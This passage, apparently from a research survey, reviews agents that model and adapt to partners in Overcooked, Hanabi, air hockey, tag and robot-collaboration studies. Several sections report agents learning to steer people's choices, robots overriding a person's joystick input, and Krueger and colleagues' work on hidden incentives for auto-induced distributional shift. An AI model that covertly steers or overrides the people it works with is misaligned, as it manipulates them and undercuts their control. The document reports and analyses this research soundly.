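MeLIBA and PACE both have components built to model the partner. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, 2025) asked whether an ordinary recurrent network would develop a partner model from the game score alone. They trained one in Overcooked with partners who differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup. An extra action let the agent tell the partner which of the two jobs to do.

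Afterwards, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode, but their accuracy rose as the episode went on. The agent also used what it had learned, since it tended to give partners the job they were faster at. When a partner with the opposite strengths took over halfway through an episode, soup production recovered and the agent reassigned the jobs.

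The probes did much worse on an agent that had met the same variety of partners but could not direct them. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that partner models form when the agent can influence what its partner does. However, the probes did better on an agent that had trained with only one partner than on the one that could not direct its partners. An agent with a single training partner had no need to tell partners apart, so the probes may have partly picked up a trace of recent events rather than a model of the partner. The Treasure Hunt results call for the same caution, because a classifier could partly identify the partner's type from RL²'s memory even though RL² adapted less well than MeLIBA.

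In a further experiment, "blind" agents could see only their own square and what they were holding. Their partners ranged from reliable to erratic. The blind agents averaged 9.43 soups per episode with new partners, compared with 5.8 for a blind agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for one without memory. An agent can evidently learn something about its partner just from how well the work is going. None of these experiments involved people, and the partners' traits were simple ones such as speed. Each episode began with an empty memory, so the experiments don't show whether an agent's model of its partner would last through a series of episodes.

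Zhang and colleagues trained an agent, CECP, to predict the next state of the game, which gave it a mild incentive to predict its partner's moves. The agent's own action is given and it can learn the rules of the kitchen, so most of the remaining uncertainty is about the partner's move. CECP predicted where its partner would step better than chance, with both simulated partners and people, and its predictions were more accurate in games with higher scores.

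A classifier could also tell from CECP's memory whether a simulated partner came from early, middle or late in that partner's training. The same classifier failed on an agent trained by self-play in the same variety of kitchens. In games with people, its groupings loosely matched the players' experience, and those it placed in the "late" group reported having played Overcooked the most. In one situation in Coordination Ring, CECP put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled. With a weak partner, it more often used the onion to complete the soup in the other pot, which ensured that at least one soup would cook.

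In games with people, CECP scored higher than five other agents, including PACE, in two kitchens where it had never trained. People also rated it highest for adapting to them. The partner model it uses to adapt seems coarse. Zhang and colleagues say the model captures general skill more than what a particular partner is about to do. An agent would need information beyond general skill to tell a soup cook from an equally skilled salad cook.

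### Changing the weights during play

Another way to adapt is to keep training the network while it plays with the new partner. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, measured how long this takes in Hanabi. Their measure, adaptation regret, adds up the points an agent misses while it adapts. For agent i and partner j over T games,

R_T(i, j) = T · C*_j − E[Σ_t C_ij^t],

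where C_ij^t is the pair's score in game t and C*_j is an upper limit, for which they used Hanabi's maximum of 25. Despite its name, this has little to do with the adaptive regret described earlier. The partner's policy is fixed here, so there is no question of how they would have reacted to different play.

An agent can have low adaptation regret without adapting quickly. An agent that scores 15 in all 200 games has a regret of 200 × 10 = 2,000. One that scores 10 in the first 100 games and 20 in the rest has the same regret, 100 × 15 + 100 × 5 = 2,000, although only the second agent learned anything. So Nekoei and colleagues also compared scores at several points along the way.

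The starting agents were trained in different ways. Independent Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, estimates the value of each action and treats the other player as part of the game. Off-belief learning, a leading method for playing with strangers, has the agent interpret earlier moves as if a fixed random policy had made them, which stops it from inventing private conventions. With the most varied set of partners, the two agents began with about the same score. The independent Q-learner was ahead after 20,000 games, but the off-belief agent overtook it after about 200,000.

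During adaptation, all the agents updated their weights by the same rule, independent Q-learning. The experiment therefore compares their starting points more than ways of learning, and it suggests that training for a good first game doesn't prepare an agent to improve quickly afterwards. Adjusting settings such as the learning rate helped, but no agent adapted well without playing thousands of games. Unlike a meta-learning agent, none of them had practised adapting during training.

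CooT's designers found no quick gains from weight updates in Overcooked either. They updated HSP's network over 50 episodes with each of nine partners. The average score stayed at 28 to 30 with very small updates and fell to 22 with larger ones.

### How many games a person would have to play

Meta-learning and imitation also need a lot of play, but with simulated partners, before the agent plays with a person. PACE trained for 30 million timesteps in the divided kitchen, and CECP for 3 billion. The table shows how much play is still needed with the new partner.

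| Agent | What changes during play | Play needed with a new partner |
|---|---|---|
| MeLIBA | Belief about the partner | Part of one game of Treasure Hunt |
| CECP | Memory of the current game | Part of one game |
| PACE | Memory of the series | Up to 5 short episodes |
| CooT | Record of the last 5 episodes | About 15 episodes |
| Hanabi agents of Nekoei and colleagues | Network weights | Thousands to millions of games |

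People will put up with the first four. At a minute per game, the length Liang and colleagues used, CooT's 15 episodes take 15 minutes. Participants in the CooT study played 32 rounds in all, but only eight with each agent, so they stopped before the point where CooT levelled off with simulated partners.

Nobody would play enough games for an agent to adapt to them through weight updates. If a game of Hanabi takes ten minutes, 20,000 games would fill more than 400 eight-hour days. A person's play would also change over that time, unlike that of the partners in the Hanabi study, which stayed fixed.

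## Predicting how a partner changes between episodes

A person who adapts may play differently in the next episode, so knowing how they played last time is not enough. The change depends partly on what the agent does now. To plan for it, the agent must learn the partner's latent dynamics, the rule f(zⁱ, τⁱ) introduced earlier for how the latent strategy z changes from one episode to the next.

Xie and colleagues designed an agent called LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent) that learns this rule from its own experience. LILI assumes the partner changes strategy only between episodes.

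### How LILI predicts the next strategy

LILI consists of three neural networks:

- The encoder reads the record of the last episode, τⁱ⁻¹, and outputs eight numbers, zⁱ, which represent the partner's strategy in the coming episode.
- The decoder receives zⁱ together with the agent's state and action, and predicts the next state and the reward.
- The policy chooses the agent's actions from the current state and zⁱ.

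Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to raise

Σᵢ Σ_t log p(s_{t+1}ⁱ, r_tⁱ | s_tⁱ, a_tⁱ, τⁱ⁻¹).

The encoder reads the record of episode i − 1, but the predictions are about episode i. It therefore has to output whatever helps to predict how the partner will play next, rather than just describe how they last played. If the partner copies the agent's last recipe, for example, the encoder learns that the partner will make soup after an episode in which the agent made soup, whatever the partner made in that episode. Nobody has to label the partner's strategies, because the states and rewards in episode i show how accurate the predictions were.

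### Why reward over a series leads to steering

LILI's policy learns from the reward summed over the whole series:

max over π of Σᵢ γⁱ · E[Σ_t R(s_t, zⁱ)].

The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) gives later episodes less weight. The formula has no explicit term for influencing the partner, but the agent's play in episode i is part of τⁱ, which affects the partner's next strategy zⁱ⁺¹ and therefore the next reward. Reinforcement learning strengthens any behavior that raises the total, including moves that lose points now but lead the partner to a strategy that earns more reward later.

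In the earlier version of the recipe game, a shared salad scores 2 points, a shared soup scores 1, and the partner copies the agent's last recipe. Both players have been making soup. If the agent continues, its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). If it switches to salad for good, it scores 0 in the first episode and 2 in each later one, for a discounted total of 2γ/(1 − γ). Switching is better when γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.9, staying with soup totals 10 and switching totals 18. At γ = 0, only the current episode counts, so the agent stays with soup even if it predicts the partner's response perfectly.

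Xie and colleagues trained both LILI and a "no influence" version, which makes the same kind of prediction but maximises only the current episode's reward. The two can differ only if the partner responds to the agent and some of the partner's strategies suit the agent better than others. In three of the simulated tasks, two involving driving and one involving landing a spacecraft, every partner strategy was equally useful to the agent, so steering the partner did not increase its reward.

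The training partners matter as well. PACE also learned from its total score over a series, but its partners' preferences stayed fixed, so it could not raise that score by changing them.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) treats the problem more generally, distinguishing incentives that merely exist, because some behaviour would raise the score, from those that the training method reveals to the learner. A learner that counts only immediate reward should have no reason to change the people it deals with, since the benefit comes later, but this safeguard can fail. In one test, agents played a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous moves and were supposed to maximise only their current reward, which meant defecting. When an outer training loop repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring learners with copies of the best, some learned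 to cooperate with their future selves.

A designer of game-playing agents could make the same mistake by training several "no influence" agents and keeping the one with the highest score over a series. Krueger and colleagues try to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stays to benefit from a change it has caused. This worked in their small tests but not in a simulation of content recommendation.

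### Trapping a target

In the point-mass task, the agent chases a hidden target on the edge of a circle. Its reward at each timestep is the negative of its distance from the target, and it can locate the target only from the rewards it receives along its path. Between episodes, the target moves 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), clockwise if the agent ended the last episode inside the circle and anticlockwise if it ended outside. The agent always starts nearer to one side of the circle, so it loses less reward reaching some target positions than others.

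The "no influence" version went straight to the target wherever it had moved. LILI learned to stop just short of the target in some episodes and go past it in others, so the target moved back and forth near the agent's starting point. LILI's final average reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an agent that could see the target and −5.05 for soft actor-critic (SAC), the same reinforcement-learning method without a partner model.

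LILI still worked when the target's steps varied at random, but it worked less well when the target had a long memory. To test the effect of memory, Xie and colleagues had the target respond to the majority of the agent's last few finishing positions, and gave LILI's encoder records of the same number of episodes.

| Episodes that the target's rule took into account | LILI's average reward |
|---|---|
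| 1 | −0.72 |
| 3 | −0.90 |
| 5 | −1.74 |
| 7 | −3.23 |
| 11 | −4.49 |

At 11 episodes, LILI did little better than SAC, which averaged −5.16 in these tests. Xie and colleagues expect people to rely on short memories. A person who learns by fictitious play, counting all of the agent's past actions, would not fit that assumption.

### Air hockey against a robot and a person

Xie and colleagues then had two robot arms play air hockey. The agent blocked shots from the striker, which aimed left, middle or right and always avoided the place where the agent had last blocked. Random movement stopped 18% of shots. SAC learned to guard one half of the table and stopped 44% of the last 100 shots, while LILI stopped 91%.

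The agent also received an extra point for each block on the left. With the "no influence" version, the striker aimed in all three directions equally often. With LILI, it aimed left 41% of the time, close to the 50% maximum for a striker that never aims the same way twice in a row. The average reward per shot was 1.15 with LILI and 1.0 with the "no influence" version.

Only the version without influence played against a person. An expert practised for ten minutes and then took 40 shots at each agent, using the robot striker's rule of aiming away from the last block. The "no influence" agent blocked 29 of 40 and SAC blocked 18 of 40. The steering version was too brittle for this test because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when a person's shots were less precise than the robot's. The result suggests that predicting a person's next strategy helps, at least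 against one expert who followed a known rule. It is no evidence that LILI can steer people. Xie and colleagues had planned a study with at least ten participants, but pandemic restrictions on their laboratory prevented it.

### SILI: rewarding a stable partner

A partner who keeps changing gives the agent little time to learn a good response to any one strategy. SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), which Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) describe in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, therefore has an explicit incentive to keep the partner's strategy the same. Its reward is

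R_total = (1 − β) · R_task − β · d(zⁱ, zⁱ⁻¹),

where d measures how much the predicted strategy has changed since the last episode. In most of the experiments the strategies fall into separate categories, so d is 1 after any change and 0 otherwise.

In one simulation, a speaker names a destination in a code that the agent must learn. The speaker may change the code unless the agent takes a detour past the speaker. SILI learned to take the detour after about 250 episodes, and then had time to learn the code. LILI began to take the detour after about 1,250 episodes but soon stopped, because it lowered LILI's task reward before the stable code brought any benefit.

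This idea is useful in cooperative games. Wang, Shih and colleagues give the example of a volleyball that falls between two teammates. If one steps back, the other knows to take the ball, and the pair begins to form a convention. However, they tested only with simulated partners, and mostly on tasks in which every stable strategy was equally good.

If some conventions are better than others, a reward for stability can keep the pair on a poor one. In the recipe game where salad is worth 2 and soup 1, moving a copying partner from soup to salad requires one change of strategy. Without discounting or a stability reward, the move increases the total reward if more than two episodes remain. With β = 0.5, more than three must remain, and with β = 0.8, more than six, so an agent with β = 0.8 would stay with soup in a five-episode series.

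### RILI: inferring the rule as well

LILI and SILI both assume that every partner changes by the same rule. Suppose the agent made salad in the last episode and the partner made soup. A partner who copies the agent will make salad next, but one who always makes soup will make soup again. LILI's encoder receives the same record in both cases, so it has to make the same prediction.

Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, present an agent called RILI (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent) that also infers the rule. It works in four steps:

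1. A strategy encoder turns the record of each episode into a code z for how the partner played.
2. A dynamics encoder reads the last four codes and outputs a second code, p, for the rule by which the partner seems to be changing.
3. A predictor combines p, the latest z and the latest record to predict the next strategy.
4. The policy chooses actions using the predicted strategy, the rule and a measure of how uncertain both are.

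A decoder that predicts the agent's rewards supplies the training signal, and the policy again maximises reward over the series. Parekh and Losey don't give the dynamics encoder the agent's past moves directly, because the strategy codes already come from records that include them. Leaving them out could still lose information. If a partner makes soup, soup and then salad, the partner may have chosen salad on a whim or copied what the agent made in the previous episode. The dynamics encoder can distinguish these cases only if the codes retain some information about the agent's moves.

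In simulation, RILI played with partners who switched among several rules, with a 1% chance of switching after each episode. It performed almost as well as an agent that could see the partner's strategy, while LILI and SILI performed closer to SAC. After training with about 300 partners in a version of the point-mass task, RILI could still play well with the first five. Its lead shrank as partners changed rules more often, because four episodes of evidence are of little use if the rule changes every five.

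### A game of tag with 22 people

Parekh and Losey tested RILI with people in a virtual game of tag, which resembles the point-mass task. Between episodes the person chose a hiding place on a circle, and the agent tried to reach it without being able to see it. In early trials everyone moved to the point opposite the agent, so the researchers limited each move to a quarter of the circle to encourage more varied play.

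RILI and LILI both started untrained. Twenty-two people played 15,000 episodes with each agent, or nearly 700 per person. The agents kept learning throughout and received no signal when a new person took over. An agent caught a person by finishing within half a radius of them, and RILI did so 37% more often than LILI.

RILI also seems to have influenced where people hid. The agent started each episode in the upper half of the circle, where it could reach people more easily. Over the last 1,000 episodes, people hid in that half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI.

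The published significance levels make both results look more certain than they are. The test statistic for catches is larger than 22 paired comparisons could produce, so the analysis must have treated episodes as independent observations, even though episodes with the same person are related. Each method also had only one continuous training run with people, so some of the difference between methods could be due to chance variation in training.

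### Two tower-building studies

Learning from scratch takes far more episodes than most people would play, so for a second study Parekh and Losey first trained both agents for 10,000 episodes with simulated people who copied the robot, avoided its last choice or ignored it. Eleven participants then played 30 episodes with each agent. In every episode the person chose one of five coloured blocks for their tower, and a robot arm tried to choose the same colour for its own. The robot never saw the person's choice and had to learn from a reward that increased the closer its choice was to the right block.

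RILI matched more blocks than LILI for 10 of the 11 people. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 85 studies. The exception was a person who accidentally used a familiar pattern with LILI and an unfamiliar one with RILI.

| | With LILI | With RILI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot chose the middle block | 86.7% | 24% |
| Person chose the middle block | 33.6% | 22% |

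LILI chose the middle block as a safe guess, since it is never far from the right one. Two participants who copied the robot also chose the middle block, which probably explains part of the difference in the bottom row. A robot can evidently influence people even when it has failed to model them. Parekh and Losey asked participants to follow one pattern rather than choose at random, so the study shows quick adaptation to consistent people. They also gave the robot a bonus when people chose the block on their right, but they do not report that the robot steered people there.

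An earlier paper, *RILI* by Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), tested steering in a more collaborative task. A robot pushed four blocks towards a person, some closer than others, and the person stacked them. The robot's goal was to get the person to build a particular tower, but the person didn't know which one. The 18 participants followed one of three assigned building rules: from the top down, from the middle out or from the ends in. The robot had never trained with the ends-in rule.

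This version, RILI-Transfer, keeps its policy fixed with a new person and retrains only the partner model. It then picks the already learned movement with the highest predicted reward, so it doesn't have to relearn how to push blocks. Within 35 episodes, it learned to space the blocks so that people usually built the target tower, including those who followed the new rule. SILI often left the blocks at similar distances, and people then stacked them roughly at random.

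Each combination of agent and rule had only about three participants. The study shows that the robot could learn and use a person's rule, but because participants were told how to respond to the blocks, it doesn't show that the robot could change the habits of someone playing freely.

### A bound for people the agent has not met

Parekh and Losey also give a PAC-Bayes bound, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". It limits how much worse an agent should do with new partners than with those it trained with. Scale the agent's cost per episode to lie between 0 (best) and 1 (worst). If the agent has trained with N partners and stops learning, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

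average cost with new partners ≤ average cost with the N partners + √[(KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N].

KL is the same divergence from a standard bell curve as in GAMMA's training penalty, applied here to the agent's codes for strategies and rules. A large value means that training has shaped the codes heavily, so good results with the training partners may owe more to their peculiarities. More partners make the margin smaller. Even if KL were zero, the margin at δ = 0.05 would be:

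| Training partners | Smallest possible margin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 22 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 |

With 22 partners, as in the tag study, the guarantee would therefore allow the cost to rise by a third of the scale. In simulations with 10 to 40 training partners, the actual cost with 1,000 new partners stayed below the bound.

The bound applies to the average over partners, so the agent may still do badly with a particular person. It also holds only if new partners come from the same population as the old ones, so an agent trained with simulated copiers and avoiders has no guarantee with people who change in other ways.

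### From opponents to partners

Most of this evidence comes from games in which the person wants the agent to fail, or at least has no reason to help it.

| Task | People | Relation between person and agent |
|---|---|---|
| Air hockey | 1 | Opponents |
| Tag | 22 | Opponents |
| Matching towers | 11 | Person free to help, avoid or ignore the robot |
| One tower together | 18 | Person helps build a tower only the robot knows |

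The method doesn't depend on the kind of game, because the encoder and policy use only the agent's own record and reward. In a cooperative game the partner shares that reward, so steering the partner towards a higher score benefits both, provided the score reflects what the person wants. Whether such steering is acceptable is a separate question. A willing partner may also be easier to predict than an opponent, who gains by changing their behavior whenever the agent learns to predict it.

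In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) tested whether an agent could steer its partner in Overcooked. Soups made only of tomatoes were worth double, and the agent had to draw its partner away from onions. It learned from just 20 recorded games between people in each kitchen, and estimated the partner's latent strategy repeatedly during the game instead of once per episode. In one game, it blocked the onions until the person headed for the tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

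With ten people, this agent scored higher than a version of LILI adapted to learn from the same recordings. When the partner was a program that always fetched onions, all the agents did about equally well, which suggests that this agent scored higher with people because it changed what they did. However, the games lasted 400 timesteps, and the study did not test whether people still preferred tomatoes in the next game.

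Some ways of steering an opponent would backfire with a partner. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), 30 people drove in a simulator while an automated car tried to merge into their lane. Each person drove 20 episodes with each of three controllers for the automated car. People increasingly refused to let the car in when it yielded predictably. A controller that acted unpredictably kept them yielding, but their median trust in it was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the predictable one. A third controller, which switched between the two approaches, got people to yield about as well as the unpredictable one, and their median trust in it was 3.

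Being unpredictable helps an agent on the road because other drivers tend to hold back when they are unsure what it will do. In the recipe game it would only lower the score, because a partner who can't tell what the agent will cook can't match it.

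## Coordinating with a partner who adapts back

The two copying cooks from earlier swap recipes forever because both of them switch at once. Suppose that after a mismatch the partner switches to the agent's recipe with probability α, and the agent switches to the partner's with probability q. They match in the next episode only if exactly one of them switches, which has probability

α(1 − q) + q(1 − α).

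This is 0 if both cooks always switch or neither ever does, and 1/2 if each flips a coin. It is 1 only if one cook always switches and the other never does.

The probability α is the partner's adaptability. If α is above 1/2, the formula is highest at q = 0, so the agent should lead by keeping its own recipe. If α is below 1/2, the formula is highest at q = 1, so the agent should follow. This choice is difficult because the agent can't see α.

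### When leading pays

An agent with the better recipe has more reason to lead, but it can lose more points waiting for the partner to switch than it gains from the better recipe. Suppose matching on A scores 8 points, matching on B scores 10, and a mismatch scores 0. The partner starts on A, and ten episodes remain. An agent that follows makes A every time and scores 80.

An agent that insists on B always fails in the first episode. Episode i fails only if the partner has refused to switch after all i − 1 earlier ones, which has probability (1 − α)^(i−1). Over N episodes, the expected number of failures is therefore

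1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)^(N−1) = [1 − (1 − α)^N] / α.

| Partner's adaptability α | Expected failures in ten episodes | Expected score for insisting on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.46 | 55.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 80.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 87.5 |

In a long series, the number of failures approaches 1/α. Insisting then beats following if 10(N − 1/α) > 8N, or α > 5/N. With 50 episodes left, insisting is better even if the partner switches only one time in eight. With five left, even if the partner switches at the first opportunity, insisting earns only 40 points, the same as following.

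An agent that doesn't know α can test the partner by making B twice, as in the earlier game where a shared salad was worth twice as much as a shared soup. The test is harder to justify here because B is worth only a quarter more than A. If the partner is equally likely to always switch or never switch, the test is worthwhile only when more than 13 episodes remain, compared with more than four in the earlier game.

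### The bounded-memory model

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*, designed a robot that makes this choice while it estimates α. Their model calls each way of doing the task a mode. If the person is in mode m_h and the robot is in mode m_r, the person's next mode is

- m_r with probability α,
- m_h with probability 1 − α.

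The memory is "bounded" because the person judges the robot's mode from only its last k moves. The model treats α as fixed for the whole task.

The robot keeps a belief over possible values of α and updates it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 start out equally likely, so their average is 0.5. If the person sticks to their own mode after a disagreement, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales, and the average falls to 0.25. If they stick to it again after a second disagreement, the average falls to 0.17. If the person instead switches after the first disagreement, the average rises to 0.75.

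The robot chooses its moves by solving a mixed-observability Markov decision process, in which it can see part of the state, such as task progress and recent moves, but not α. It weighs the immediate loss from a disagreement against what the disagreement may reveal or change.

The model leaves out a good deal about people. In the model, a person is as likely to switch after the fifth disagreement as after the first, regardless of the pair's scores. It also doesn't account for someone who gives way once and later drifts back to their old habit.

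### Carrying a table and clearing one

In the first test, a person and a robot had to carry a table out of a room. They could turn it so that the robot faced either the door, which gave its sensors a clear view of the exit, or the room. If they tried to turn it in opposite directions, the table didn't move and they lost time, just as players lose points for a mismatch in the recipe game.

The 69 participants were more likely to adopt the robot's strategy when it used the model than when they had cross-trained with it (p = 0.036). In cross-training, the person and the robot practise together and swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preferences. This comparison favours the model, since a robot that has learned to do things the person's way gives them little reason to change. Participants also found the robot that used the model more trustworthy than one that followed the best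 strategy and ignored their adaptability (p = 0.048).

In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) moved to a task in which the robot could overrule the person. Participants used a joystick to direct a robot arm towards one of two bottles, but only the robot's own actions moved the arm. Each person said which bottle they wanted, and the researchers then made the other one the better choice, worth 11 points to the robot instead of 10.

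With those rewards alone, the robot would always ignore the joystick, so the researchers subtracted 0.32 points for each timestep in which the robot appeared to be heading for a different bottle from the person's. Four such timesteps take away 1.28 points, more than the better bottle adds, so insisting on that bottle raises the total score only if the person is likely to switch quickly. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) reports that the robot starts by moving straight ahead, which suits either bottle, and watches whether the person follows or keeps pushing to one side.

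Fifty-one people each did the task three times with one of three robots. With the robot that estimated the person's adaptability, 12 of 16 people steered towards the better bottle at least once, and 9 of 16 did so in the last trial. With the robot that always helped people reach the bottle they chose, only 2 of 17 changed bottles. The third robot always went to the better bottle, whatever the person did.

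Trust in the robot that estimated adaptability averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in the robot that always followed its own plan (p = 0.010). The obedient robot had the highest ratings, but its lead was not significant.

Surprise may explain some of the lower trust in the robot that never followed people's inputs. The researchers warned people in two of the groups that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they do not report warning the group that used this robot. They also decided which bottle was better only after hearing which one the person wanted, and the two bottles stood symmetrically on the table. People who switched therefore did so because the robot insisted, not because they could see any advantage.

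People are more likely to adapt to a robot that tells them what to do than to one that only insists through its movements. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017) reports that in an online version of the table task, 60% of people adapted to the robot's movements alone, while everyone adapted when it could also give commands such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise". People trusted the robot about equally in both cases. The statement "I think I know the best way of doing the task" was much less effective than commands, because participants doubted it.

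### NestRL and the interactive POMDP

The bounded-memory model describes a partner who reacts to the agent but doesn't try to work out what kind of player it is. An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP) can represent a partner who does. It adds a model of the partner to the state of the game:

interactive state = (s, m), where m = (b, π).

Here, s is the state of the kitchen, b is the partner's belief about the kitchen and the agent, and π is the policy the partner follows given that belief. The partner's belief may include models of the agent, which may include models of the partner, so a designer has to limit the nesting. One way is to use the levels of the cognitive hierarchy that Loftin and Oliehoek proposed. A level-1 player has a belief about which level-0 player it is with, such as a cook who always makes the same salad. A level-2 player has a belief about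 which level-1 player it is with, so it can account for the fact that its partner is watching it.

Solving an I-POMDP exactly is impractical, so Biswas and colleagues approximate the solution through the order in which they train the players. Their method, NestRL, has three stages in the three-salad kitchen:

1. The designers write three level-0 cooks by hand, one for each salad.
2. They train level-1 partners with these cooks. A level-1 partner doesn't know which cook it has, so it must learn to recognise the salad and help make it.
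3. They freeze the level-1 partners and train the level-2 agent with ten of them, again without telling it which one it has.

The agent's recurrent network summarises everything it has seen in the five-episode series, and it learns from the game reward alone.

### Waiting, leading and probing

Training taught some players to lead and others to follow, although nobody programmed these roles. Level-1 partners learned to wait. In 85.5% of episodes they committed to a salad after the level-0 cook did, typically five timesteps later. If both players wait, they can use up a whole episode of 40 timesteps without starting a dish.

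The level-2 agent learned to commit before its partner, and did so in 79.6% of episodes. Agents trained only with level-0 cooks committed first in 23% to 46% of episodes. When the level-2 agent committed first, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the agent's salad 84% of the time.

More episodes did not fix the problem for those agents. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the work, reports that the agents kept switching between recipes when paired with adaptive partners. In series of 25 episodes, the best of them averaged about 65% success, compared with 93.5% for the nested agent.

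The pair succeeded in 88.7% of episodes when the agent committed first and 83.1% when the partner did, but the difference was not significant. Both figures exclude episodes in which no ingredient reached the plate, so they omit the worst standoffs.

Leading does not work if the partner can't follow. In a second kitchen with six salads, each partner could make only two, and the agent had to find out which. It learned to pick up one ingredient and hold it. Partners who could use that ingredient typically responded with an ingredient of their own after 12 timesteps, compared with 29 for those who couldn't. The agent nearly always waited for this response before putting anything on the shared plate.

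The agent's first ingredient suited the partner in 87% of episodes, compared with the third expected from random picks. When the first pick was wrong, the agent switched to a suitable ingredient in 61% of episodes, and 21% of those succeeded. Episodes with a wrong first pick and no such switch all failed, so only about 13% of wrong first picks ended in a finished dish. Probing rarely saves the current episode, and most of its benefit presumably comes in later episodes, when the agent remembers what this partner can make.

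### Does the training or the network matter more?

Biswas and colleagues trained six network designs in two ways, either with level-0 cooks only or by the nested method. The table gives success rates in the three-salad kitchen with new level-1 partners. "Generalist" is a plain recurrent network with memory across episodes.

| Design | Trained with level-0 cooks | Nested training |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL's own network | 63% | 82% |
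| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| LIAM with memory across episodes | 35% | 92% |

Every design improved, and NestRL's own network gained the least. The training partners mattered more than the network. However, the test partners came from the same process as the partners in nested training, which gave the nested agents an advantage. Each design also faced level-1 partners built with that same design, so small differences between rows are weak evidence that one design is better than another.

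Nested training also helped in a different kind of game, in which two players had to stand beside the same fruit and pick it up at the same moment. All the agents succeeded in 93% to 95% of episodes with fixed partners, but with adaptive partners NestRL succeeded in 86% and the next best agent in 58%.

A language model can lead without any of this training. ProAgent, running on GPT-6.1, succeeded in 89% of episodes in the three-salad kitchen, compared with NestRL's 82%. Any partner there can make any salad, so an agent can succeed by picking one and starting. In the six-salad kitchen, ProAgent succeeded in only 33% of episodes, compared with NestRL's 77%. ProAgent learned something about its partner during a series, as its success rate rose from 16% in the first episode to 46% in the fifth. The other network designs scored 28% to 41% in this kitchen, but Biswas and colleagues report results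 for them only with their original training, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of NestRL's network from that of its training.

### The theorem about private signals

Nested training is also meant to prevent the private signals that agents develop when they train together. The success rate of the jointly trained agents described earlier dropped by 81 percentage points with new partners, compared with 4.9 to 27.7 points across the six nested designs.

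Biswas and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the difference. They define a signalling convention as a way of playing that relies on an arbitrary code and is incompatible with every other solution to the game. Nested training never produces one if three assumptions hold:

1. The level-0 policies are hand-written and contain no such code.
2. At each level, the learner maximises its average score with at least two lower-level partners, and a single policy exists that is a best response to all of them.
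3. The lower-level partners stay frozen while the learner trains.

The designer can guarantee the first and third assumptions but may not be able to satisfy the second. In the recipe game, no policy is a best response to both the soup cook and the salad cook, because the agent has to guess in the first episode. An Overcooked agent can watch before it commits, but watching uses up time. Even if a suitable policy exists, training may only approximate it. In the fruit game, level-1 agents succeeded with their training partners in 93% to 95% of episodes, which is close to perfect but less than the theorem requires.

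If the second assumption does hold, the conclusion follows almost directly from the definition, because a policy that is a best response to several ordinary partners cannot depend on a code that fails with all ordinary partners. But the theorem doesn't rule out habits shared by a whole population. Ten level-1 partners trained the same way might all treat a picked-up onion as a firm commitment to making onion salad, and the agent would learn to rely on that. A person, though, might pick up the onion only to move it out of the way.

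### Twenty-five people in the three-salad kitchen

Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play two series of five episodes with NestRL and two with PACE. The person and agent delivered a salad in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE (p = 0.024). Success rose during a series with NestRL but stayed roughly flat with PACE, and this difference was significant. People rated NestRL 4.42 out of 7 for adapting to them and PACE 2.56, and they felt less rushed with NestRL. They also rated NestRL higher for proactiveness, the trait closest to leading, but that difference was not significant.

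In this study, PACE had trained only with level-0 cooks. Nested training raised PACE from 56% to 83% in simulation, matching NestRL, so the human result is better evidence for the training method than for NestRL's network. The rise during a series may also be partly due to people learning that the agent goes first.

### Conventions that differ in value

All the salads are worth the same, so NestRL only has to get the pair to agree on one. Sriraman and colleagues study games in which some conventions are worth more than others and each partner can follow only some of them. An agent must find out whether its partner can switch with it to a better one, as in the example with recipes A and B.

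ConventionPlay first trains a population by self-play and groups its members into conventions by how well they score together. It then trains each level-1 partner with a random subset of at least two conventions, but never all of them. The final agent trains with both these partners and the original fixed ones, whereas NestRL's agent trains only with level-1 partners. Because some partners will follow the agent and others won't, it has a reason to test them.

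The table shows normalised scores in three games where every convention has a different value. It compares the better of ConventionPlay's two versions with the best of seven other agents. The best other agent is not always the same one.

| Game | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay / best other | Adaptive partners: ConventionPlay / best other |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing matching actions, 20 times in a row | 36.6 / 37.4 | 52.6 / 48.1 |
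| Meeting at one of six landmarks | 60.6 / 56.5 | 66.1 / 53.7 |
| Building an object with tools | 44.7 / 44.3 | 53.7 / 14.5 |

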